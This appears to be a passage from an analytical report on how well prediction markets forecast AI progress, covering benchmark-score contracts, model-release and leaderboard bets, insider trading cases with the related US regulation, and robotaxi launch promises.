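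EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Chen's system had also passed 85%, so the contract should pay Yes on either reading of its rules. If it does, the June price gets a Brier score of 0.30 and the automated account's forecast gets 0.77.

Earlier prices for a win by the end of 2026 had not been much more informative. In 2024, the 22 traders in Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* gave it a 58% chance. The price in another Manifold market was 42% soon after ARC-AGI-2 came out, and the contract with the January 2027 deadline later ranged from 35% to 55%. These prices avoided a large error by staying fairly close to even odds for roughly two years, but in June 2026, with less than five months left to submit entries, they still gave little indication that the prize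 was about to be won.

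## Benchmark score thresholds: FrontierMath, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam

Most benchmark contracts pay if the best AI score on a test reaches a stated number by a stated date, and are not tied to a prize. This makes them some of the simplest AI questions to bet on. Many concern FrontierMath, SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam.

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The main set, Tiers 1–3, has 295 problems, and Tier 4 has 43 harder ones. SWE-bench Verified tests programming by having an AI fix 500 problems from real Python projects, most of them simple bugs, according to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025).

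*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third benchmark, usually called HLE. It has 2,500 questions from across academic disciplines. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, and the organizers considered only questions that the leading models of the time failed to answer correctly.

### How a ladder of thresholds gives a forecast

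Venues often list several contracts on the same score, each with a higher threshold than the last. The difference between two adjacent prices is the probability that the score will land between those thresholds. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* had five such contracts. On 25 May 2025, their prices were 98.9% for a score above 10%, 93% for above 25%, 55% for above 50%, 18% for above 75% and 6% for above 90%.

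| Best HLE score in 2025 | Calculation | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 100 − 98.9 | 1.1% |
| 10% to 25% | 98.9 − 93 | 5.9% |
| 25% to 50% | 93 − 55 | 38% |
| 50% to 75% | 55 − 18 | 37% |
| 75% to 90% | 18 − 6 | 12% |
| Above 90% | 6 | 6% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median forecast is a score of about 53%. The mean is about 54%, close to the 53.8% that Manifold displayed.

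The actual highest score on 2 February 2026 was 38.3% on the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, which created HLE with Scale AI, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). It fell in the 25% to 50% range, the most likely of the six, but was well below the median.

In a ladder of contracts on minimum scores, a higher threshold should never have a higher price, because any score of at least 90% is also at least 85%. Kalshi's prices broke this rule in May 2026. Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026) shows last trades of 7 cents for a score of at least 90% and 6 cents for at least 85%, which implies a probability of −1% for a score from 85% up to 90%. The 70% contract showed a price of zero because nobody had traded it.

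The midpoints between buy and sell offers on Kalshi made more sense, giving a median of about 62%. But the 65% contract had attracted only $8 in trades and the busiest one $751, so these prices reflected very few people's opinions. Prices in small markets can also differ widely. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will Al achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark*, which had seven traders, gave a 61% chance of reaching 85% before 2027. Three months later, Kalshi's price for the same threshold was 6 or 7 cents.

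Two markets on the same score can give different probabilities, even on one venue. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* divided the possible scores for 2025 into ten ranges. On 24 May 2025, the probabilities of the ranges from 50% upwards added up to 37%, while a day later the ladder put the chance of a score above 50% at 55%. At those prices, a trader could have bought No on the ladder for 45 and all the ranges above 50% for 37, a total of 82, and one of the two positions would have paid 100.

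That profit was safe only if both markets resolved on the same score. The ladder's rules allowed Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources", while the other market's rules allowed other sources only if the leaderboard was out of date. Traders may have expected this difference to lead to different scores, or the play-money profit may not have been worth the trouble.

### How the 2025 prices did

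Manifold also ran markets on the best SWE-bench and FrontierMath scores by the end of 2025. In late October, traders in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* put a 59% probability on a score between 75% and 85%. The best score was 80.9%, within that range.

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* did worse. It gave a 57% probability to scores below 35% and only 9% to the 40–45% range, which contained the result of 40.7%.

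Adding up the prices of all the ranges above a threshold gives a price for that threshold, so all these markets can be scored in the same way. The table gives their average Brier scores and the score of a forecast that treats every result from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

| Market | Date of prices | Time left | Thresholds | Brier score | Equal-chance forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench ranges | 29 October 2025 | 2 months | 5 | 0.027 | 0.289 |
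| FrontierMath ranges | 29 October 2025 | 2 months | 5 | 0.181 | 0.192 |
| HLE ladder | 25 May 2025 | 7 months | 5 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| HLE ladder | 6 December 2025 | 25 days | 3 | 0.005 | 0.108 |
| HLE ranges | 24 May 2025 | 7 months | 9 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| HLE ranges | 1 August 2025 | 5 months | 9 | 0.125 | 0.117 |

The SWE-bench prices were far better than the equal-chance forecast, but the FrontierMath prices barely beat it. The HLE range prices got worse between May and August, as Manifold's probability for the correct range fell from 22% to 13%. Luck also helped the equal-chance forecast somewhat, since the FrontierMath and HLE results were fairly close to the middle of the scale.

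These six rows contain 36 threshold forecasts but only three results, which are related, so an average for the whole table would mean little.

Metaculus forecasters also expected too much of AI early in the year. In February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, with the middle half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025) had a median of 64.6% for HLE, with the middle half between 50.6% and 75.1%. Both actual scores were about 25 percentage points below the median and well below the middle half. Only 14 or 15 people had contributed to each forecast.

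Prieto found the opposite in the older Metaculus tournament, where AI did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected. Raising these two forecasts to correct for that error would have made them less accurate.

Higher thresholds were easier to judge. Metaculus resolved No on *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which had 293 forecasters. Polymarket's contract on a FrontierMath score of 90% in 2025 attracted $191,000, according to Struct, although the best score that year was below 45%. Without earlier prices, neither outcome is strong evidence of forecasting skill.

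One contract on 2026 has probably been decided too. In May, Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave an 82% chance that AI would reach that score on SWE-bench Verified in 2026. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If the market resolves to 2026 on that result, the May price will have a Brier score of 0.03, though only eight people had traded.

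### Why these contracts are easier than most

A record benchmark score cannot fall unless somebody revises it, so traders know the lowest that the final record could be. They can also see how quickly the record has been rising. In early 2025, a trader in the SWE-bench market pointed out that the top score had risen from 54.2% to 62.2% in December and had hardly changed since. Companies usually publish benchmark results when they launch a model, so traders know when to look for news. Most contracts also name the leaderboard that decides the outcome, which leaves less room for dispute than a term like "AGI" does.

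Once a model passes a contract's threshold, there may be nothing left to forecast. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. Polymarket had contracts on whether an OpenAI GPT model would reach 45% or 50% by 30 June 2026. In March, Struct already showed the 50% contract trading at 99.9 cents.

A visible trend is less useful for forecasting when no model has passed the threshold yet. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that the best single-run score Epoch had seen was 29%. Manifold's traders had good reason to favour a final score below 35%, but the record rose by nearly 12 points in the last weeks of the year.

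### Which score counts

A model's score depends on the test setup. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Epoch AI later measured about 10%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the smaller o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a tool for running Python code.

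Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes on 31 January 2025, presumably because of the 32% figure. Manifold also used that figure to settle an older version of its year-end market early. One trader objected that OpenAI's number was more than twice Epoch AI's and that scores from different set-ups could not be compared. Another replied that OpenAI had used a stronger system without cheating, but conceded that Manifold might have to reverse the settlement if the official source rejected the figure.

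That source was AI Digest, a website whose forecasting survey the year-end markets copied. Its rules allowed tools unless they gave the AI an unfair advantage over people, and limited computing costs to what a person would earn for the same work. An AI could not submit several answers and keep whichever one the grader marked correct.

By October 2025, there were three plausible figures for the state of the art on FrontierMath. The best single run had scored 29%. Traders discussing Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* cited 49% for an OpenAI agent with 16 tries, and Epoch AI counted 57% of the problems as solved at least once by some model. A contract with a 45% threshold could have resolved yes or no, depending on which figure its rules used.

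HLE has the same problem with tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that Scale AI's official leaderboard excludes tool use. Traders in Manifold's range market asked whether web search was allowed, and one wondered about a live chat with human experts.

The choice of leaderboard made a large difference to Polymarket's prices in 2026. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a score of 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Yet in mid-May, Polymarket's *Claude score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* (2026) showed only an 18% chance that a Claude model would reach 45%. The contract counted only scores on Scale AI's leaderboard, so traders were betting on whether Scale AI would list a high enough score in time. By 8 June, the price had risen only to 23%, according to Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55% on Humanity's Last*.

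The 45% contract had attracted $135,000, but most of the May trades Struct lists were worth less than $10. As with the 2026 olympiad contract, the price mostly reflected the ruling traders expected.

Leaderboards can also be out of date. A March 2026 copy of Scale AI's page lists a top score of 25.3% and a last update of 7 August 2025. At about the time of that copy, a Polymarket contract on GPT reaching 35% traded at 99.9 cents, according to Struct, so traders must have been relying on newer results published elsewhere.

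A few weeks' delay in testing can decide how a year-end contract resolves. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, but Epoch AI's testing software kept timing out, so its staff ran the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model scored 31%, against a previous record of 19%. In late October, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* had given a 50% chance to a year-end score between 10% and 20% and a 5% chance to one between 30% and 40%. The winning range depended on whether Epoch AI finished testing before the new year.

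### Faulty questions and the 2026 FrontierMath contracts

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Faulty questions therefore limit how high scores can go, and traders have to estimate that limit. One Manifold trader reasoned that the best SWE-bench score would probably pass 90% if 3% of the questions were faulty but not if 7% were. Another pointed out that OpenAI was already reporting scores on only 477 of the 500 questions.

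Epoch AI estimated the SWE-bench error rate at 5% to 10%, which suggests a ceiling between 90% and 95%. Claude Opus 5 scored above that ceiling, at 97%. The estimate may have been too high, or models may have learned some of the expected fixes from their training data. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* says that the benchmark is heavily exposed in public training data and that later audits found flawed tests.

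Errors in FrontierMath's problems made its highest achievable score much lower than people thought. The Metaculus question about a score above 85% listed an error rate of "probably 10%" as one consideration. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a second version, which corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five.

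Those tiers originally had 300 problems, so 172 of them, or 57%, needed no correction. If a model could get no credit on the others, the highest possible score on the first version was 57%. The true ceiling may have been a little higher, because a model's answer can sometimes match a faulty key.

This changed what Polymarket's contracts on OpenAI's GPT models were about. These were their Yes prices in the months before the second version came out:

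| Threshold by 30 June 2026 | March | 25 April | Mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 99.9 cents | Not known | 100 cents |
| 50% | 99.9 cents | Not known | 100 cents |
| 60% | Not known | 24 cents | 66 cents |
| 70% | Not known | 7 cents | 25 cents |

In the week to 25 April, the 60% contract fell 38 points to 24 cents, according to Orrery's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 60% on the FrontierMath*. GPT-5.5 Pro came out that month and scored 52.4%, which may explain the fall. By mid-May, after Epoch AI had announced its review, the price had nearly tripled to 66 cents, although the commentary on Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026) says the review had made traders less optimistic.

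A higher price made sense. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the second version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.5 Pro may well have passed 60% on the corrected problems without getting better at mathematics. The 60% contract had become a bet on whether Epoch AI would finish its corrections by the end of June and whether Polymarket would accept the new scores.

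Polymarket's rules named Epoch AI's leaderboard but didn't specify a version of FrontierMath. Manifold's rules for *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* already provided for using the version most comparable to the original if the benchmark changed significantly.

The same revision also affected longer contracts. In May, Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* was priced at 23%. A score of 90% was probably impossible on the first version, however capable the AI. A month later, Fable 5 was three points short of 90%. Traders who had studied only the trend in scores would have missed the revision, which was the main reason for the change.

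### A survey of 421 forecasters

AI Digest's survey provides non-market forecasts for comparison. It recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

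| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

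The FrontierMath median was much closer to the actual result than the venues' early forecasts were. In February 2025, when the Metaculus median was 65.7%, traders in a cash version of the Manifold market put a 38% chance on a score of 65% or more. Manifold then closed the cash version and paid traders at the current prices instead of on the actual result.

The survey respondents may have been partly lucky. AI Digest added o3's results a few weeks after the survey opened, so some people had based their forecasts on much lower scores. Epoch AI saw signs of this in the explanations for SWE-bench forecasts. On FrontierMath, the outdated score was only 2%, which could have held down forecasts that would otherwise have been too high.

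The results are less exact than the table suggests. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better. The median forecasts also don't show how confident forecasters were, so they can't be used to test calibration.

On Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extrapolated from earlier progress. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, and that guess made the forecast worse.

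The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings went up, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Like the contracts on AGI announcements, these questions depended on what a company decided to say.

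People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the later group's small advantage could have been chance. The 2025 results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's dates for human-level AI.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss, partly because its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

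## Model release dates and leaderboard rankings: forecasting skill or inside information

Much of the money bet on AI is on what companies will do in the next few weeks. The two most traded kinds of contract are on whether a company will release a named model by a certain date and on which company will lead a public ranking at the end of the month. Staff at the company may already know the release date, and anyone can check the ranking on the last day before betting. A good record on these contracts could therefore come from inside information or late bets rather than skill at forecasting AI.

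### What the contracts pay for

Polymarket's contracts on GPT-5.5 paid Yes holders if OpenAI made the model available to the general public by the stated date. According to Struct, a direct successor to GPT-5.4 under another name could also count, but a new flagship called GPT-6 could not. Yes holders would therefore have lost if OpenAI had released only a new flagship called GPT-6 by that date, even if it was far better than anyone expected.

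Polymarket's leaderboard market for August 2025 used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. Under the rules given in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner was the company whose model had the highest score at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with "style control" (the site's correction for things like length and formatting) turned off. Ties went to the company first in alphabetical order, so Google would have beaten OpenAI.

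These contracts attract far more money than the ones on AGI. In June 2026, the contract on Anthropic leading at the end of the month had a trading volume of $1.79 million, according to Struct. That is about 26 times the volume that Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI had when its price was 14 cents.

A price can be easy to move even when the total volume is large. Struct showed Anthropic at 91% when the volume on it was $1.78 million, and at 84% when the volume was $1.79 million. Allowing for rounding, at most about $20,000 of trading accompanied the 7-point fall.

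### GPT-5 and the August 2025 leaderboard

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday, 7 August 2025. Shortly before, Polymarket's price for a release by that Sunday was 75%, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The article attributed the price to press leaks and to remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a podcast and on X. It also mentioned speculation that insiders had made large purchases from new accounts. The release met the Sunday deadline but missed another contract's 5 August deadline by two days.

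The launch also mattered for the leaderboard market. On launch day, Goldman (2025) asked in Fortune whether GPT-5 would help OpenAI become the undisputed leader in AI again. But Google won the August market under Polymarket's rules, and OpenAI's contract finished at zero.

Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the prices some traders paid for the OpenAI contract, but not when they paid them. One bought No at an average of 26.8 cents, which implies that Yes cost about 73 cents at some point. Others bought Yes at averages between 16 and 52 cents. Because the contract resolved No, a price of 73 cents gets a Brier score of 0.53, more than twice as bad as always forecasting 50%. Traders could learn from Altman's hints and the leaks that a launch was near, but not how visitors to a website would rate the new model against Google's.

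### GPT-5.5 in April 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported that day that Polymarket's price for a release by 23 April had risen from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The price for a release by 30 April had risen from 89% to 98.9%. Traders who held bets on a release by 15 April lost them, as the model came out eight days after that deadline. That contract had drawn 580 traders and $152,000 in volume, according to Struct.

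| Contract | When the price was read | Yes price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 | Days before release | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| OpenAI leads on 31 August 2025 | Date not known | About 73% | No | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 | A week before release | 64% | Yes | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 | Release day | 93% | Yes | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 April 2026 | A week before release | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |
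| GPT-5.5 by 30 April 2026 | Release day | 98.9% | Yes | 0.0001 |

The four GPT-5.5 rows count as a single case, but the prices were fairly informative about timing. A week ahead, traders gave a 72% chance (64/89) that the release would come by 23 April if it came by 30 April. Fan and colleagues found that prices on military conflicts contained little information of this kind. Companies want customers to know about a new product and often have to put parts of it into public software before launch, whereas armies have good reasons to avoid giving advance warning.

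### Four sources of accuracy

Public trends can explain only part of the GPT-5.5 price. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, with GPT-5.1 in between, so a new version came out about every nine weeks. Someone who knew only this would give any week about an 11% chance, or somewhat more if the last release was a while ago. Traders put the chance at 64% a week before the release, so they were probably using more than the schedule.

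Leaks gave traders better information. Over the following week, the odds of a release by 23 April rose from about 1.8:1 to more than 13:1. It takes some skill to find a leak and judge how soon a launch will follow. But that skill helps only when a company has a model nearly ready to launch, and nobody can find a leak about a model that doesn't exist yet.

Employees who know the launch date can trade on it too, and you can't tell from the price alone who moved it. If the price rises before a leak becomes public, someone may already have known, whereas a rise afterwards suggests that traders were reading the news. Two prices a week apart are not enough to tell which happened with GPT-5.5.

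Some prices are accurate because almost nothing is left to predict. On the morning of 31 August 2025, a trader could see from the leaderboard who was likely to win at noon. Similarly, when GPT-5.5's price was 98.9% on release day, the model was hours from launch or already out.

Leaks, insiders and late readings can together produce an excellent record even if nobody can forecast AI progress. Suppose a venue settles 100 contracts, and outsiders know too little to price any of them better than 50 cents. In 60 of them, a leak or an insider moves the correct side to 90 cents before an analyst records the price. The average Brier score is then 0.106, much better than the 0.181 for early AI prices on Manifold. The same traders would still score 0.25 on a question without leaks or insiders.

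### Bets by company staff

At least one AI company, OpenAI, has fired an employee for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI's policies forbid such use of its information. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the public does not know whether they concerned release dates.

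Wired also reported 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets around events such as the launches of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. For the browser, 13 new wallets bet $309,486 within 40 hours of the launch, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, as The Information reported.

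A new account that bets heavily on the right date may belong to an OpenAI employee, or to someone who saw a leak or got lucky, so this evidence doesn't prove that the account holders worked at OpenAI. Anyone who searches only for new accounts that won is bound to find some lucky ones. A fair test would also count the new accounts that bet just as heavily and lost.

The best-documented case of alleged insider trading at a company that develops AI involves bets on Google's search data, not on AI models. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering over those bets. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million. The internal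 tool that allegedly supplied the data carried a banner reading "Google Confidential". The CFTC, the federal regulator, filed a civil complaint the same day, according to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026).

Google put Spagnuolo on leave. The charges against him are unproven, but they suggest how large such bets can be. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made about one-ninetieth of what he allegedly made.

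Companies and venues have since become stricter. The Information found that more technology companies were extending their stock-trading rules to prediction markets. Polymarket and Kalshi had previously courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo. Polymarket tightened its rules in March 2026, and by April it was saying that insider trading "has no place" on its site (Beecher Local, *Soldier's insider trading case puts prediction markets to the test*, 2026). It has also referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026).

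Kalshi is adding employment checks, risk scores for new markets and a better process for whistleblowers, according to Traders Union's *CFTC seeks comment on event contract rule changes for regulated markets*. Kalshi has caught insiders in much smaller markets. Pollard (2026) reports that YouTuber MrBeast's company fired a video editor after Kalshi noticed the editor's "near-perfect" bets, worth about $4,000, on MrBeast's videos.

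### The US rules in late 2026

*CFTC Cracking Down on Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, from Today's General Counsel, describes two provisions the CFTC relies on. Rule 180.1 covers people who misappropriate important non-public information and trade on it or pass it on. Section 4c(a)(4) of the Commodity Exchange Act bars government employees from trading on non-public information about government action. In March 2026, the CFTC's head of enforcement, David Miller, named insider trading on prediction markets as one of five priorities, according to *Prediction Markets* from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

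Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that enforcement under Rule 180.1 has depended on whether the trader breached a duty to the source of the information. Knowing more than other traders is not in itself an offence. An OpenAI engineer who bets on a launch date from an internal schedule would breach a duty to OpenAI, but a trader who finds the same date in software that anyone can download probably would not.

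The CFTC's authority also depends on whether these contracts are "swaps", a kind of financial contract it regulates. Defendants in two criminal cases say they are not. One is Gannon Van Dyke, a former soldier who allegedly helped plan the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while betting on it. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) describes an October 2026 hearing at which Van Dyke's lawyer argued that the bets were gambling because a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome. The judge seemed sceptical, mentioned Venezuela's oil, and said the core of the alleged crime was a government official's use of confidential information. The trial is set for 7 December.

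Tupikova (2026) reports in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* that prosecutors call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" and say they meet even the test applied by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Spagnuolo's lawyers made a similar argument in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They say that if a bet on search rankings is a swap, so is a charity raffle. They also argue that the United States has no authority over a foreigner who bets on a foreign site, since a Panama-based entity runs Polymarket's main market and US residents may not use it. A specialist in financial regulation expects the swap question to reach the Supreme Court. If the courts require a direct economic connection, contracts on model releases may be more likely to qualify as swaps than contracts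 on search rankings, because a launch can affect a company's revenue.

The CFTC approved new reporting rules in November 2026 for certain event contracts whose traders put up the full possible loss in advance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The rules take effect on 29 January 2027 and require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

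An earlier CFTC proposal included each customer's employer and occupation in the data to be reported, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. An exchange could use that information to check whether people betting on a model launch work for the company that makes the model. But the proposal applied to exchanges registered with the CFTC. The suspicious OpenAI bets came from cryptocurrency wallets, apparently on Polymarket's offshore market, so such a rule might have missed them.

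### Whether insiders make prices more accurate

An insider can correct a price that other traders have got wrong. Spagnuolo allegedly bet against Donald Trump and Pope Leo XIV being Google's most-searched person of 2025, even when Polymarket gave them high probabilities, according to Fortune (2026). The engineer also allegedly bet on the singer d4vd, whose price was near zero but who turned out to be the right answer. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast would have been better off if these bets had moved the prices further.

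A small group of traders seems to be responsible for most of Polymarket's accuracy. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million accounts, in which 3.14% of them accounted for most of the price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. The study identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information. Even if all of these were in the 3.14%, they would make up less than 4% of that group. This suggests most informed traders aren't insiders, though a few insiders with large bets could affect prices more than their number suggests.

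Insider trading also doesn't guarantee an accurate price. Van Dyke allegedly staked about $34,000, and *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) puts his alleged profit at $409,881. On those figures, he paid less than 8 cents for every dollar he collected. The contracts were still very cheap in the days before the operation, when someone who knew of it was allegedly buying. Six new wallets bought Yes for as little as 10 cents only hours before Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024. An insider who wants a large profit has a reason to buy quietly and keep the price low for as long as possible.

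The main argument against allowing insiders is that they drive away other traders. Suppose a $1 contract has a 50% chance of resolving Yes, and a trader offers to sell either side to anyone. One customer in ten knows the outcome, and the rest pick a side at random. When a customer buys Yes, the chance that Yes is correct rises to 55%, because the customer might be an insider. The seller therefore has to charge 55 cents to break even, and the same is true for No. If four customers in ten are insiders, the break-even price is 70 cents.

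Ordinary customers would then pay 70 cents for something worth 50 cents to them, and many would stop trading. The losses could also discourage careful researchers, since insiders who already know the answer can bet against them. The damage to prices would be greatest on questions where no insider knows the answer, because those prices depend entirely on research.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket's public trading records let outsiders find the 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser. But *ForesightFlow* (2026) warns that finding insiders afterwards is much easier than spotting them while they trade, and that their trades can shape the price when people rely on it most.

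If a price is accurate because insiders are trading, its accuracy is evidence of access to a company's plans. The price can be very useful to someone who wants to know whether a model will come out this week, but it gives little reason to trust the same traders on a question that nobody inside the company can answer.

### What an insider could know about AGI dates

Employees can know a launch date a few weeks ahead because the company has already chosen it. They may know months ahead how an unreleased model performs in internal tests, or which models the company plans to train next. Some will know a year or two ahead how much computing power the company has ordered. No employee can know in 2026 what a research project in 2029 will find, or whether the company's leaders in 2030 will want to say they have achieved AGI.

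Even a few months before a result, a lab's employees may not know it is coming. OpenAI's olympiad result surprised many of its own staff, so a typical employee who traded on that contract in the spring of 2025 might have had little advantage over an outsider.

Staff at AI companies have better evidence than the public about how quickly unreleased models are improving and whether new training methods work. This evidence could improve their forecasts of AGI, but it would not tell them the date. They might also overrate their own company's progress or know little about its competitors', which matters for Kalshi's contract because an announcement by any company counts.

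Knowing the event in advance may not be enough to win a bet either. Prosecutors say Van Dyke also bet on a US invasion of Venezuela by 31 January, and Polymarket decided that the operation did not count as an invasion. Similarly, an engineer who knew that a system would match people at most intellectual work by 2029 would still have to guess whether the company would call it AGI.

Inside information could become important as an AGI deadline approaches. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involve contracts on whether something will happen by a given date, as the AGI contracts do. Staff who learned that their company was about to announce AGI could buy Yes on the contract with the nearest deadline. Prices for later deadlines should rise too, since an announcement next month would also satisfy a contract that runs to 2030. But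 staff who learned only that no announcement was coming that month would have almost no new information about 2030.

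## Robotaxi and driverless-car launch dates

A company can miss a launch date it chose itself if the product isn't ready. Driverless cars have a long history of missed dates, so contracts on robotaxis (driverless taxis) help to show whether traders believe company promises. If traders do, AGI-date prices may simply reflect what AI executives say.

Many of these contracts refer to a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road. At level 3, the person can look away but must take over when prompted. A level 4 car needs no human driver, though it may work only in certain areas or weather. A level 5 car can drive anywhere.

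### What the companies promised

In December 2015, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted complete autonomy in about two years, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution!* (2025) from DSHR's Blog. Tesla's 2016 claims included a staged video of a car driving itself, Hetzner (2025) writes in *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day*. In 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis for the following year. In 2023, he was still predicting that 3 million Teslas would "suddenly" be able to drive themselves, according to *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025).

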